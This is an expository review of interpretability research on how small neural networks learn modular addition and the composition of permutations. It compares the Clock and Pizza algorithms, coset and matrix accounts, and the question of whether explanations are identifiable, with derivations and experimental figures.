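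If the even part is essential, networks with odd activation functions should also fail to learn addition. The evidence is mixed. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained networks with several activation functions on data in which some answers were wrong. Those with ReLU or squaring learned to add unseen pairs, while those with the identity function x or tanh, a smooth odd function, did not. But in Swaroop's *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), tanh networks trained on correct data got 99.6% of unseen sums right.

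In Swaroop's tanh networks, the output phases followed the usual rule only up to a half turn, so some neurons' output waves were flipped. This may be because a constant offset in a neuron's input moves it to a curved part of tanh, which gives the neuron's response an even part although tanh itself is odd. Tanh curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so neurons with opposite offsets would need opposite output waves. Neither paper tests this idea, and it would not explain why the other group's tanh networks did not learn the same solution.

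### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues analyse ReLU directly. They trained transformers in which every attention head gives a fixed weight of ½ to each position, so the heads cannot multiply and the MLP layer has to form all the products. Up to a scale factor, the input to a neuron with phase φ is again cos(w(a − b)/2) times cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the size of the first factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, can move outside the ReLU. This size is the same for all neurons with frequency w.

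What remains is a sum over neurons. Each neuron contributes ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ), multiplied by a number that depends on the size of its weights. Yip and colleagues read this as a familiar way of estimating the area under a curve. One draws a row of narrow rectangles that reach up to the curve and adds up their areas. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands and how high it is, and the size of its weights determines the width. With enough neurons, the sum approaches the integral

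∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle, from −π to π.

Let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), and the integral still covers one full turn. The identity for the cosine of a difference splits the integral into two parts. The sine part is zero by symmetry, which leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ)·cos 2θ. ReLU sets cos θ to zero where it is negative, so only angles between −90° and 90° contribute, and over that range the integral of cos θ·cos 2θ is ⅔.

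Without ReLU, the integral over the full circle would be zero, because a pure wave has no component at twice its frequency. ReLU cuts off the wave's negative half, and the remaining bump has a component at twice the original frequency. The output weights extract this component, which is how the layer gets from half of w(a + b) to w(a + b).

The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| remains, as it did with squaring, but as an absolute value instead of a square. Expanding it into waves and summing over all frequencies again produces false peaks at 2a and 2b, but at about a third of the height of the true peak instead of half. In trained networks, many neurons also carry a weaker second frequency that partly offsets this factor.

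### How many networks fit

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the key frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, a single frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the input to ReLU and over 98% in the output weights. For frequency 12, the rule that the output phase is twice the input phase explains over 99% of the variance. The researchers also compared the sum over neurons with the exact integral on every input and found an error of 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

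They then repeated the analysis on a total of 151 networks that differed in their random starting weights and in their training sums:

| Criterion | Networks that meet it |
|---|---|
| Every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output weights | 100 of 151 |
| Fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons have different main frequencies | 27 more |
| The output phase is twice the input phase at every key frequency (R² above 0.9) | 78 of the 100 |
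| The gaps between neighbouring phases are larger on average than their standard deviation | 54 of the 100 |

The last criterion is a weak test of whether the phases are roughly evenly spaced. Points placed at random on a circle have gaps whose standard deviation is about as large as their average, so about half of all networks would pass by chance. Even spacing is not essential, however, since wider rectangles can fill wider gaps. The size of the error is better evidence. Across the 100 networks, all the measured errors were below 10% for 295 of the 358 key frequencies (82%).

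Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most trained networks. Of the 151 networks, 78, or just over half, meet the strict criteria for frequency and phase. Most of the 27 near misses probably work in the same way, but the researchers measured errors only in the 100 networks that met the first criterion. At least 24 networks, those with ten or more mismatched neurons, might do something partly different. They can't be identified by their accuracy, because all the networks were trained long enough to add every pair correctly.

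The account also concerns a simpler relative of the 2023 network. In the 2023 network, the heads vary their attention, and two of them multiply waves themselves. A ReLU layer can produce the missing products by numerical integration, but establishing that the 2023 network's layer does so would require the same measurements on its neurons.

### Gromov's earlier formula

Andrey Gromov had already published a formula for adding with squaring neurons in *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (2023). In Gromov's network, a and b have separate input weights, so each neuron has one phase for a and another for b, and its output phase is their sum. If the two input phases are equal, this becomes the rule that the output phase is twice the input phase.

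If the separate phases are independent of each other, the terms from u² and v² still depend on the difference between the phases, so they cancel over many neurons like the other unwanted terms. The same holds for ReLU. Swaroop proves that a ReLU neuron in Gromov's construction contributes, on average, 4/(3π²) times cos(w(a + b − c)), with no factor that depends on a − b. The false peaks therefore arise because a and b share their input weights, as in a transformer with a single embedding table. Squaring a sum does not inevitably produce them.

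Yip and colleagues acknowledge that Gromov's formula compactly describes what such a layer could compute, but object that Gromov did not give enough evidence that trained networks follow it. Gromov had shown that the trained weights are roughly waves of a single frequency, though a network with such weights might still use them in another way. The criticism is fair, because a formula that solves the task shows only that a network could work this way. Showing that a trained network does so requires comparing the formula with the network's phases, magnitudes and activations.

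Swaroop's own measurements partly support the criticism. In ReLU networks that added modulo 97, with 256 neurons and separate weights for a and b, the input weights were nearly square waves rather than cosines. They took one of two values almost everywhere, with intermediate values only where the sign changed. A cosine explains at most 81% of the variance of a perfect square wave.

With ideal square waves instead of cosines, each number contributes either +1 or −1, so the neuron is active only when both contribute +1. This happens when a lies in the half of the circle set by the neuron's phase for a, and b lies in the half set by its phase for b, which is generally a different half. The neuron therefore detects a combination of inputs rather than computing a smooth product. Averaged over many phases, such neurons still produce the wanted term, with a coefficient of 2/π², about one and a half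 times as large as with cosines.

The difference between a cosine and a square wave is therefore a useful part of the remainder. When Swaroop built ReLU networks from scratch with 64 neurons, those with square input waves got 44% of the sums right and those with cosines got 37%. With squaring neurons instead of ReLU, square waves got 80% and cosines 96%. Other ReLU networks do learn cosines. In the experiments modulo 23, fitted cosines matched the input weights almost perfectly, so the wave shape must depend on the architecture or the training conditions as well as on ReLU.

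Swaroop also tested whether the neurons outside the explanation affect the answers, which had not been done for the 79 poorly described neurons of the 2023 network. About 23 of the 256 neurons in these networks had no dominant frequency. Setting the outputs of all such neurons to zero changed the accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average, so in these networks they contribute almost nothing to the answers.

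### Does training always produce single-frequency neurons?

All of these derivations assume that each neuron has one main frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how training could bring this about. If the starting weights are small, the amplitudes of a neuron's frequencies grow independently. A frequency's amplitude grows faster the larger it already is and the closer the frequency's output phase is to twice its input phase. Growth also improves this alignment, so a small early advantage soon becomes large and one frequency ends up dominating the neuron. The proof covers squaring neurons early in training.

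Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that this outcome is not guaranteed. The counterexample is a ReLU neuron trained alone on the full addition table. It starts out active for only one pair, 0 + 0, and its output weights favour the wrong answers. Training lowers its activity to zero, after which ReLU passes no signal and the weights never change again.

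The frozen input weights are the same for every number except 0. A pattern that singles out one number contains every frequency equally, so for p = 113 each of the 56 frequencies has 1/56 of the total strength. Memana proves that random starting weights lead to such an outcome with nonzero probability, though the proof gives no estimate of that probability. An appendix drafted by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol adds a case in which the neuron stays active and memorises a single sum.

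A lone neuron cannot learn modular addition, so the result does not contradict the findings on networks with hundreds of neurons. It does rule out the argument that every neuron must end up with one frequency because training always produces this. Anyone describing a particular network still has to check its neurons one by one, and a few may be inactive or may have memorised something.

### The right structure and the wrong answers

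Swaroop's main experiment shows that a network can contain the structure the explanation describes and still not behave accordingly. The networks trained on 30% of all sums, and in some runs Swaroop replaced up to 30% of the training answers with random wrong ones. With 30% of the answers replaced, the networks got only 0.40% of the unseen sums right, less than the 1% expected from guessing. Yet in the neurons with a clear main frequency, the output phase still equalled the sum of the two input phases almost exactly.

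Swaroop then read off each neuron's main frequency and phases and built a new network from them, with ideal square waves for the input weights, ideal cosines for the output weights and equal magnitudes throughout. This network got 95.8% of the unseen sums right. The same procedure on random weights gave about 1% accuracy, so the information must have come from the trained network. Even networks trained on correct data contained much of this information before they could generalise. When they had just memorised their training sums and got none of the unseen ones right, the rebuilt versions got 85% of the unseen sums right.

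Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already in the network. The results support this for the frequencies and phases. But the rebuilding discards everything else, including the parts that store the wrong answers, and makes all neurons equally strong. When Swaroop kept the learned magnitudes and offsets of networks that had only just memorised their training sums, the rebuilt versions did considerably worse, with accuracies between 37% and 63%. At that stage, the networks had the right frequencies and phases but not yet the right balance between their neurons.

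The corrupted networks resemble the 2023 network halfway through training. Both have the structure for adding, but the part that the explanation leaves out determines most of their answers to unseen sums.

Wrong training answers do not always have this effect. When Wang, Yao and colleagues trained much wider networks on 80% of all pairs, with a tenth of the answers wrong, the frequencies and phases again aligned. The outcome depended on weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. Without it, the networks memorised all the training answers and got no unseen sums right. With a moderate amount, they learned to add and did not memorise the wrong answers.

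## Can a close fit hide a different algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues' formula for their network's logits explained 95% of the variance, but they had no rival formula to try on the same data. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found one in networks of nearly the same design. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues, and others in which every head gave the same fixed weight to both numbers. Both kinds learned to add every pair correctly and placed the numbers on circles, but they seemed to get from the two points to the answer in different ways. Zhong and colleagues named the familiar method, in which the network multiplies waves, the Clock, and the other method the Pizza.

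### Averaging instead of multiplying

Heads with fixed attention weights cannot multiply, only add. The Pizza algorithm works within this limit:

1. The embedding places a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, as in the Clock.
2. The attention heads average the two points, which gives the midpoint between them, somewhere inside the circle.
3. The MLP layer doubles the midpoint's angle.
4. The output weights compare the result with the position of each candidate answer c.

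On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 15° gives 30°, the position of 1, which is the sum of 10 and 3 on the clock. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1. Their midpoint lies on the other side of the centre, at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is again 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

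A network can double an angle without multiplying two inputs. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons with opposite inputs add up to an absolute value. Trained layers approximate cos 2t more closely by using many neurons with different phases, which together perform the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues found.

The two algorithms give these logits at a single frequency:

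Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is the same for every candidate, so the right answer still scores highest. But when a and b lie far apart on the circle, the factor shrinks all the scores and the right answer's margin over the others.

### Three ways to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues first measured gradient symmetry. For 100 random combinations of a, b and c, they computed the direction in which moving a's embedding would raise the logit of c fastest, did the same for b, and took the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the Pizza algorithm, only the average of the embeddings matters, so the directions coincide and the score is 100%. For the Clock formula, the cosine is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. The network with fixed attention scored 99.37%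 and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.36%. The second score is far below 100% but well above zero, so by this measure that network was not a pure Clock.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues grouped the input pairs by this difference, took the standard deviation of the logit within each group, averaged these values, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm, and near 1 if it has no influence. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

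For the third test, they kept only one of the three main circles in the fixed-attention network's embedding and compared all 205,379 logits with both formulas. They repeated this for each circle. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%.

Even for a perfect Pizza network, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance by the same measure, so the 75% fit does not mean that three quarters of the network works like a Clock. The fit is high because both formulas contain cos(w(a + b − c)) and differ only by a factor that is never negative, so they always favour the same candidates. If nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm, an analyst might have concluded from the 75% that the network was a somewhat noisy Clock, with a quarter of the variance left to explain.

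The network with ordinary attention also had an unexplained pattern. With only one circle left, its logits for the correct answers varied with a + b, although the Clock formula makes them all equal. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the output step becomes inaccurate when the other circles are missing.

Zhong and colleagues also mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions and changed the width of the networks. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks tended to learn the Pizza. After several tries, they obtained a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention, at eight times the usual width. Its gradient symmetry was 99.5% and its distance irrelevance was 0.156. So a network's design doesn't determine which algorithm it learns. They suggest that networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

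These results cover only some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers met their strict criterion for circular embeddings. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the study of those networks' algorithms for future work.

### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza algorithm can fail when its two inputs are opposite or nearly opposite on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network cannot use it to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but for the pairs that come closest, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| falls to 0.03, and a small disturbance can change the answer.

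Using several circles mostly fixes this. The three main circles in the fixed-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that are ten apart, such as 20 and 10, are nearly opposite at frequency 3, where the factor is 0.03. The factor is also low at frequency 44, at 0.13, but it is 0.93 at frequency 17, so the network can get the answer from that circle. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of all sums right. For the three main circles together, Zhong and colleagues report 91.4% in one place and 99.7% in another. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every sum right.

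The fixed-attention network's embedding contained three more circles, each at twice the frequency of a different main circle. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Doubling the frequency doubles the angle between two numbers, so numbers on opposite sides of the main circle are next to each other on the accompanying one. For example, 10 and 20 are neighbours at frequency 6.

The midpoint on the accompanying circle already has the angle w(a + b), up to a half turn, where w belongs to the main circle. No doubling is needed, and the output weights can use it directly. Zhong and colleagues found that its contribution to the logits is close to

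−cos(w(a − b))·cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are opposite on the main circle, w(a − b) is 180° and its cosine is −1. The two minus signs cancel, so the term favours the right answer exactly where the main circle fails. When only an accompanying circle was left in the embedding, this formula explained 97.2% to 97.7% of the variance in the logits.

Yet these circles contributed little to the finished network's accuracy. On their own they gave 16.7% accuracy, and removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, or about ten wrong answers among 3,481. They seem to matter more early in training. In a network trained for only 600 passes through the data, removing one such circle reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form to make up for the weakness of the main ones, and that weight decay later prunes their influence on the output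 but leaves them visible in the embedding. Judging the circles by the embedding alone would therefore overestimate their role.

### A Pizza network with the logits of a Clock

Yip and colleagues' networks also had fixed attention, so the Pizza formula should have fitted their logits better than the Clock formula. But in the network they studied most closely, the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance and the Clock formula explained 98%.

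To find out why, they split ReLU into its ½|x| and ½x parts. The logits from the ½|x| part alone gave a 99% fit to the Pizza formula and an 85% fit to the Clock formula. The layer was therefore running the Pizza algorithm after all, and the small ½x part was changing the shape of its output.

The ½x part of the neurons' main waves cancels across the layer. But most neurons also carry a weaker wave, and in about 84% of the neurons across the 151 networks the strongest of these has twice the main frequency. Its phase is about twice the main phase plus 180°. If its size is β times that of the main wave, it adds the following to the neuron's input:

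−β·[cos(2wa + 2φ) + cos(2wb + 2φ)] = −2β·cos(w(a − b))·cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)

The ½x part passes on half of this, and the output weight multiplies it by cos(wc + 2φ). Both waves now contain 2φ, so they no longer cancel. Averaged over all phases, their product leaves half of cos(w(a + b − c)), and the neuron contributes

−(β/2)·cos(w(a − b))·cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the same term that the accompanying circles produce. Together with the Pizza term from the ½|x| part, the logits at one frequency become

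[C·|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − D·cos(w(a − b))]·cos(w(a + b − c))

where C and D are positive. Let m stand for |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Since cos(w(a − b)) equals 2m² − 1, the bracket is C·m + D − 2D·m². The constant D keeps the scores up when m is close to zero. The last term lowers them most when a and b are close together, where the Pizza algorithm has margin to spare. (Yip and colleagues print its coefficient as a square in an appendix and count the term as a further gain, but the algebra makes it a loss.)

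The effect is to flatten the bracket. The table shows its value for C = 1 and D = ⅜:

| Angle between a and b on the circle | Pizza term alone | With the secondary frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 150° | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.38 |

A perfect Clock would have the same value in every row. With this ratio of D to C, the Clock formula would explain 99% of the variance and the Pizza formula 86%, which is almost exactly what Yip and colleagues measured. By the formulas above, the secondary wave has to be only 16% of the main wave's size, or about 2.5% of the variance in a neuron's input. A description of the neurons that was 97.5% complete would therefore predict the wrong formula for the logits.

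Zhong and colleagues would not have seen this in their test with single circles, because isolating a main circle also removes its accompanying circle. They also trained their networks with much stronger weight decay, 2 instead of 0.01. If weight decay prunes the accompanying circles, as they conjecture, this difference could explain why the compensation was stronger in the networks of Yip and colleagues.

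A network whose heads cannot multiply can therefore match the Clock formula even better than the network of Nanda and colleagues did, so their 95% fit does not by itself show that their network was a Clock. Two of its heads multiply waves, which is better evidence. But at the three key frequencies where no head does this, the MLP layer receives much the same input as in a Pizza network. Their network may well have combined the Clock and Pizza methods.

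### One algorithm or two?

Two 2025 papers with several researchers in common argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not separate algorithms, but the claim means something different in each paper.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy that both share and compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each neuron still responds to a group of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and a few frequencies are enough to single out one answer. In the paper's experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the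 modulus, whether the network had ordinary attention, fixed attention or none.

The claim is convincing at this level, but it doesn't conflict with Zhong and colleagues' claim. McCracken and colleagues say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry out the same strategy. They also acknowledge that their central theorem holds for any neuron that computes a wave. The theorem therefore cannot show whether a network multiplies or averages its inputs.

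*On the geometry and topology of representations* makes the stronger claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". For each pair (a, b), the researchers treated the inputs to all neurons with the same main frequency, before ReLU, as the coordinates of a point. The points should form a circle in a Clock, because all pairs with the same sum land on the same spot, but fill a disc in a Pizza network, because midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. The researchers found a disc in both the Pizza and the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each case, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance for the frequency they examined.

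They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most strongly. With either kind of attention, these pairs tended to have a close to b, as expected from a Pizza network. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the two kinds of attention differed by 0.034. Two designs without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that keeps them side by side, differed by 0.289.

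The paper also contains evidence against its own conclusion. When the researchers computed gradient symmetry over all combinations of a, b and c, the two kinds of attention differed by 0.775 on average, much more than the 0.208 for distance irrelevance. The ranges overlapped on both measures, so neither could classify every network. An appendix reports that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention receive a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication, and describes attention as a weak nonlinearity. The theorem that rules out the Clock assumes that every neuron receives only a wave in a plus a wave in b. This assumption excludes multiplication, so the case against the Clock depends on how well real neurons fit it.

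The fit is good for most neurons. McCracken and colleagues replaced the first layer's inputs with such simple sums, including in networks with ordinary attention, and accuracy stayed at 100% under most of the training conditions they tried. This is good evidence that those networks can answer correctly without products from the attention heads. The products may still have an effect, because accuracy doesn't change as long as the right answer scores highest. The disc also leaves up to 1% of the variance unexplained, and the secondary frequencies show how much a few per cent can change. McCracken and colleagues also found that secondary frequencies fade as networks get wider, so the importance of such terms may depend on network size.

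Training conditions may account for some of the disagreement. Compared with the networks of Zhong and colleagues, the 703 networks of each design were trained with different learning rates, far weaker weight decay and 90% of the sums instead of 80%. This objection does not apply to the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues released, and the disc found there is the most direct evidence against their account. That network's gradient asymmetry still needs an explanation. The disc describes the neurons' inputs for the 3,481 real pairs, whereas the gradients measure what happens when an embedding moves slightly away from its usual position. Attention weights that depend on the embeddings could affect the gradients much more than the disc.

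Other researchers have not settled on one view. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, credits Zhong and colleagues with showing that several algorithms exist for the same task, and also cites the 2025 work that unified them. Both can be right if "algorithm" means the detailed steps in the first case and the overall strategy in the second. Networks with ordinary attention appear to do mostly what Pizza networks do, with a varying amount of multiplication added. The evidence supports neither a clean division into Clocks and Pizzas nor the claim that attention heads never multiply.

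## What if several explanations fit the same network?

The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza concerned networks with slightly different designs. In another case, two teams studied the same design on the same task and still reported different algorithms. The task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one.

### Multiplying rearrangements

Suppose four numbered cards are in a row, 1 2 3 4. Swapping the first and third cards gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing the row then gives 4 1 2 3. Together, the two steps have the same effect as moving the last card to the front. Reversing the row first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1, the same result as moving the first card to the end.

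Mathematicians call such a collection of rearrangements a group. Combining any two members, which is called multiplying them, gives a member of the group. One member changes nothing, and every member can be undone by a member of the group. Bracketing a series of steps differently doesn't change the result. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under modular addition, where the order in which two numbers are added doesn't matter.

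Five cards have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply. The networks use a separate embedding for each of the two rearrangements, pass them through one layer of ReLU neurons (usually 128), and output a logit for each of the 120 possible answers.

### The explanation by matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that these networks multiply square tables of numbers, called matrices. The matrices come from a representation of the group, which assigns a matrix to every member so that multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of their product ab. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations and contain the familiar cosines and sines. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found for modular addition is therefore a special case of the proposed one.

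For five cards, the smallest useful representation is the sign, which is 1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The "standard" representation comes from moving the five entries of a list in the same way as the cards. This never changes the sum of the entries, so only four dimensions matter and the representation uses 4 × 4 matrices.

The proposed algorithm has three steps:

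1. The embeddings turn a and b into their matrices.
2. The ReLU layer multiplies the two matrices, which gives the matrix of ab.
3. The output weights multiply the result by the matrix that undoes each candidate c, and score c by the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

The trace is largest when c equals ab. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of cards that c and ab put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which agree with it on three cards, score 2.

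Chughtai and colleagues checked this on one main network, which used the sign and standard representations. The traces explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and the two representations accounted for nearly all of the embeddings. Removing the standard matrix of ab from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is higher than the loss from guessing evenly among 120 answers (4.79).

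The ReLU layer was again the least explained component. In the neurons that used the standard representation, the matrices of a, b and ab together explained 88% of the variance, but the product ab accounted for only 11.3%. Removing the remaining 12% did not affect performance, and the researchers suspected that this remainder was a by-product of multiplying with ReLU. They worked out how the neurons multiply for representations with a single number, such as the sign, but not for larger ones.

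### The explanation by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. The rearrangements that leave the fifth card in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another that does too. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the first card to the fifth place.

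A single neuron can help detect whether the product belongs to this coset. The first rearrangement moves the first card to some intermediate place, and the second moves a card from some intermediate place to the fifth. If the two intermediate places are the same, the product moves the first card to the fifth place.

The neuron's input weights give the five middle places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value for one rearrangement and subtracts the value for the other, so its input is zero exactly when the places match. If the input is positive, the neuron becomes active and favours answers that do not move the first card to the fifth place. A partner neuron with opposite signs does the same when the input is negative. The neurons for all 25 combinations of starting place and final place together rule out every wrong answer.

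In 128 networks for five cards and 100 for six, over 99% of neurons showed at least some of this pattern, and most showed it almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that lacked it did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 networks. The output weights of neurons that detect the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, although such neurons often share a representation. The matrix explanation does not predict this difference.

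Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication apart from the sign, and they showed why the logits had seemed to support matrix multiplication. A network that counts the cosets that c and ab share is counting the cards that c and ab put in the same place, and this number is the trace plus 1. The good fit of the logits therefore supports both explanations equally.

They also tested their own explanation by altering the networks, and the alterations had the expected effects. But *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the alterations on networks that added modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so a network cannot add by sorting numbers into cosets.

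| Change to the network | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results are much the same, so they cannot be evidence for cosets in particular. Different results could have counted against the coset explanation.

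The explanation also has gaps. Many choices of the five values give zero when the places match, but some would also give nearly zero when the places do not match, which would make the network fail. The explanation does not cover why a network ends up with good values. It requires the output weights to be lower for answers inside the coset, but does not specify the weights. It also omits the bias, a constant added to each logit, which Wu and colleagues found to be large.

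Both original papers used the word "completely" in their abstracts, one for characterising what such networks learn and the other for reverse-engineering them.

### A structure that explains both patterns

Wu and colleagues found that both papers were right about individual neurons. Each neuron uses a single representation and takes nearly constant values on cosets. They showed that any neuron with both properties must have a more specific structure.

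In the standard representation, the five places correspond to five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and the matrices only rearrange these points. A neuron's value for a place is the position of that place's point along a fixed direction, which is the same for all neurons in the circuit. Each of the 25 combinations has one neuron, or a few that act as one. Up to a scale factor, the output weight for a candidate is −4/5 if the candidate makes the neuron's move, such as first place to fifth, and 1/5 if it does not.

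These details determine the logits. A wrong answer's logit is lower than the right one's by the total activity of the neurons whose moves the wrong answer makes. Suppose that the five values are again 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and that a wrong answer differs from the right one only in having two cards swapped. Its logit is then lower by the difference between the values of the two middle places where those cards stood, which ranges from 2 to 8. The trace gives all these wrong answers the same score, because each agrees with the right answer on three cards. Such differences may be part of the 15% of the variance that the traces left unexplained.

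The neurons don't need partners with opposite signs either. For any wrong answer, the positive and negative differences over the five cards cancel exactly, so ReLU keeps half of their total size. The smallest gap is also the same for every pair of inputs, whereas in modular addition it depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

The new explanation also solved a puzzle from the first paper, which was why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The second representation needs at least ten points instead of five, and so at least 100 neurons instead of 25. The number of points also predicts how all the representations of this group rank by how often networks learn them.

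But the explanation fits only some networks. In 45 of 100 networks trained on five cards, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons used different directions or that some of the combinations were missing. They say they understand roughly half of the networks, partly based on proofs of the networks' accuracy. All 100 have the properties described in the two earlier papers, so neither property is enough to establish how a network gets its answers.

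*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this structure. It analyses networks with squaring neurons that train on a group's complete multiplication table. It proves that, from almost any random start, each neuron ends up with a single representation, counting a representation and its mirror image as one. Each matrix describing the neuron's weights also simplifies until two directions determine it, and the output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had already measured the same relations in ReLU networks.

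The proof uses an approximation of the loss that holds while the logits are small, and it applies to each neuron separately. For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, He and colleagues could not prove that the neurons' directions spread out in a way that gives the right answers, although their test network reached perfect accuracy.

The theorem also does not restrict neurons to a small set of points. If an arbitrary direction replaced one of the five points, a neuron would generally respond differently to each of the 120 rearrangements and would show no cosets. The theory therefore supports the claim that networks use representations but does not explain the cosets, which may depend on ReLU. In the squaring networks, the representations a network ends up using depend on the random starting weights, which favour larger matrices, and not on the number of points.

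### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to check every candidate.

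Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first listed its subnetworks and ran each one on its own. Of these, 85 gave the right answer on every test input. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value had to follow from the gates before it. The 85 circuits allowed an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

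They also started with two algorithms for XOR and worked back to the network. One algorithm computes "a or b" and "not both" and requires both to be true. The other computes "a but not b" and "b but not a" and requires either to be true. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate values. To test a match, they changed a value in the algorithm and the matching activity in the network to what they would be on another input, then compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

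As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but not to one.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. If adding a connection to a working circuit does no harm, the larger version counts as a second circuit. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may contain two copies of it, in which case both explanations are true but incomplete. The networks take only two inputs, each either 0 or 1, which put few constraints on a neuron's role.

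To see whether the problem was limited to such simple tasks, the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output. The researchers could not count the circuits in the earlier layers, so the total for the whole network is unknown.

Testing the candidate explanations on unusual inputs can fail to separate them, even if the tests go far beyond the training data. Suppose one circuit computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) and adds them, while another finds the larger and smaller of the two numbers and subtracts the smaller from the larger. Both give the distance between a and b, whether the inputs are 0 and 1 or −300 and 5,000.

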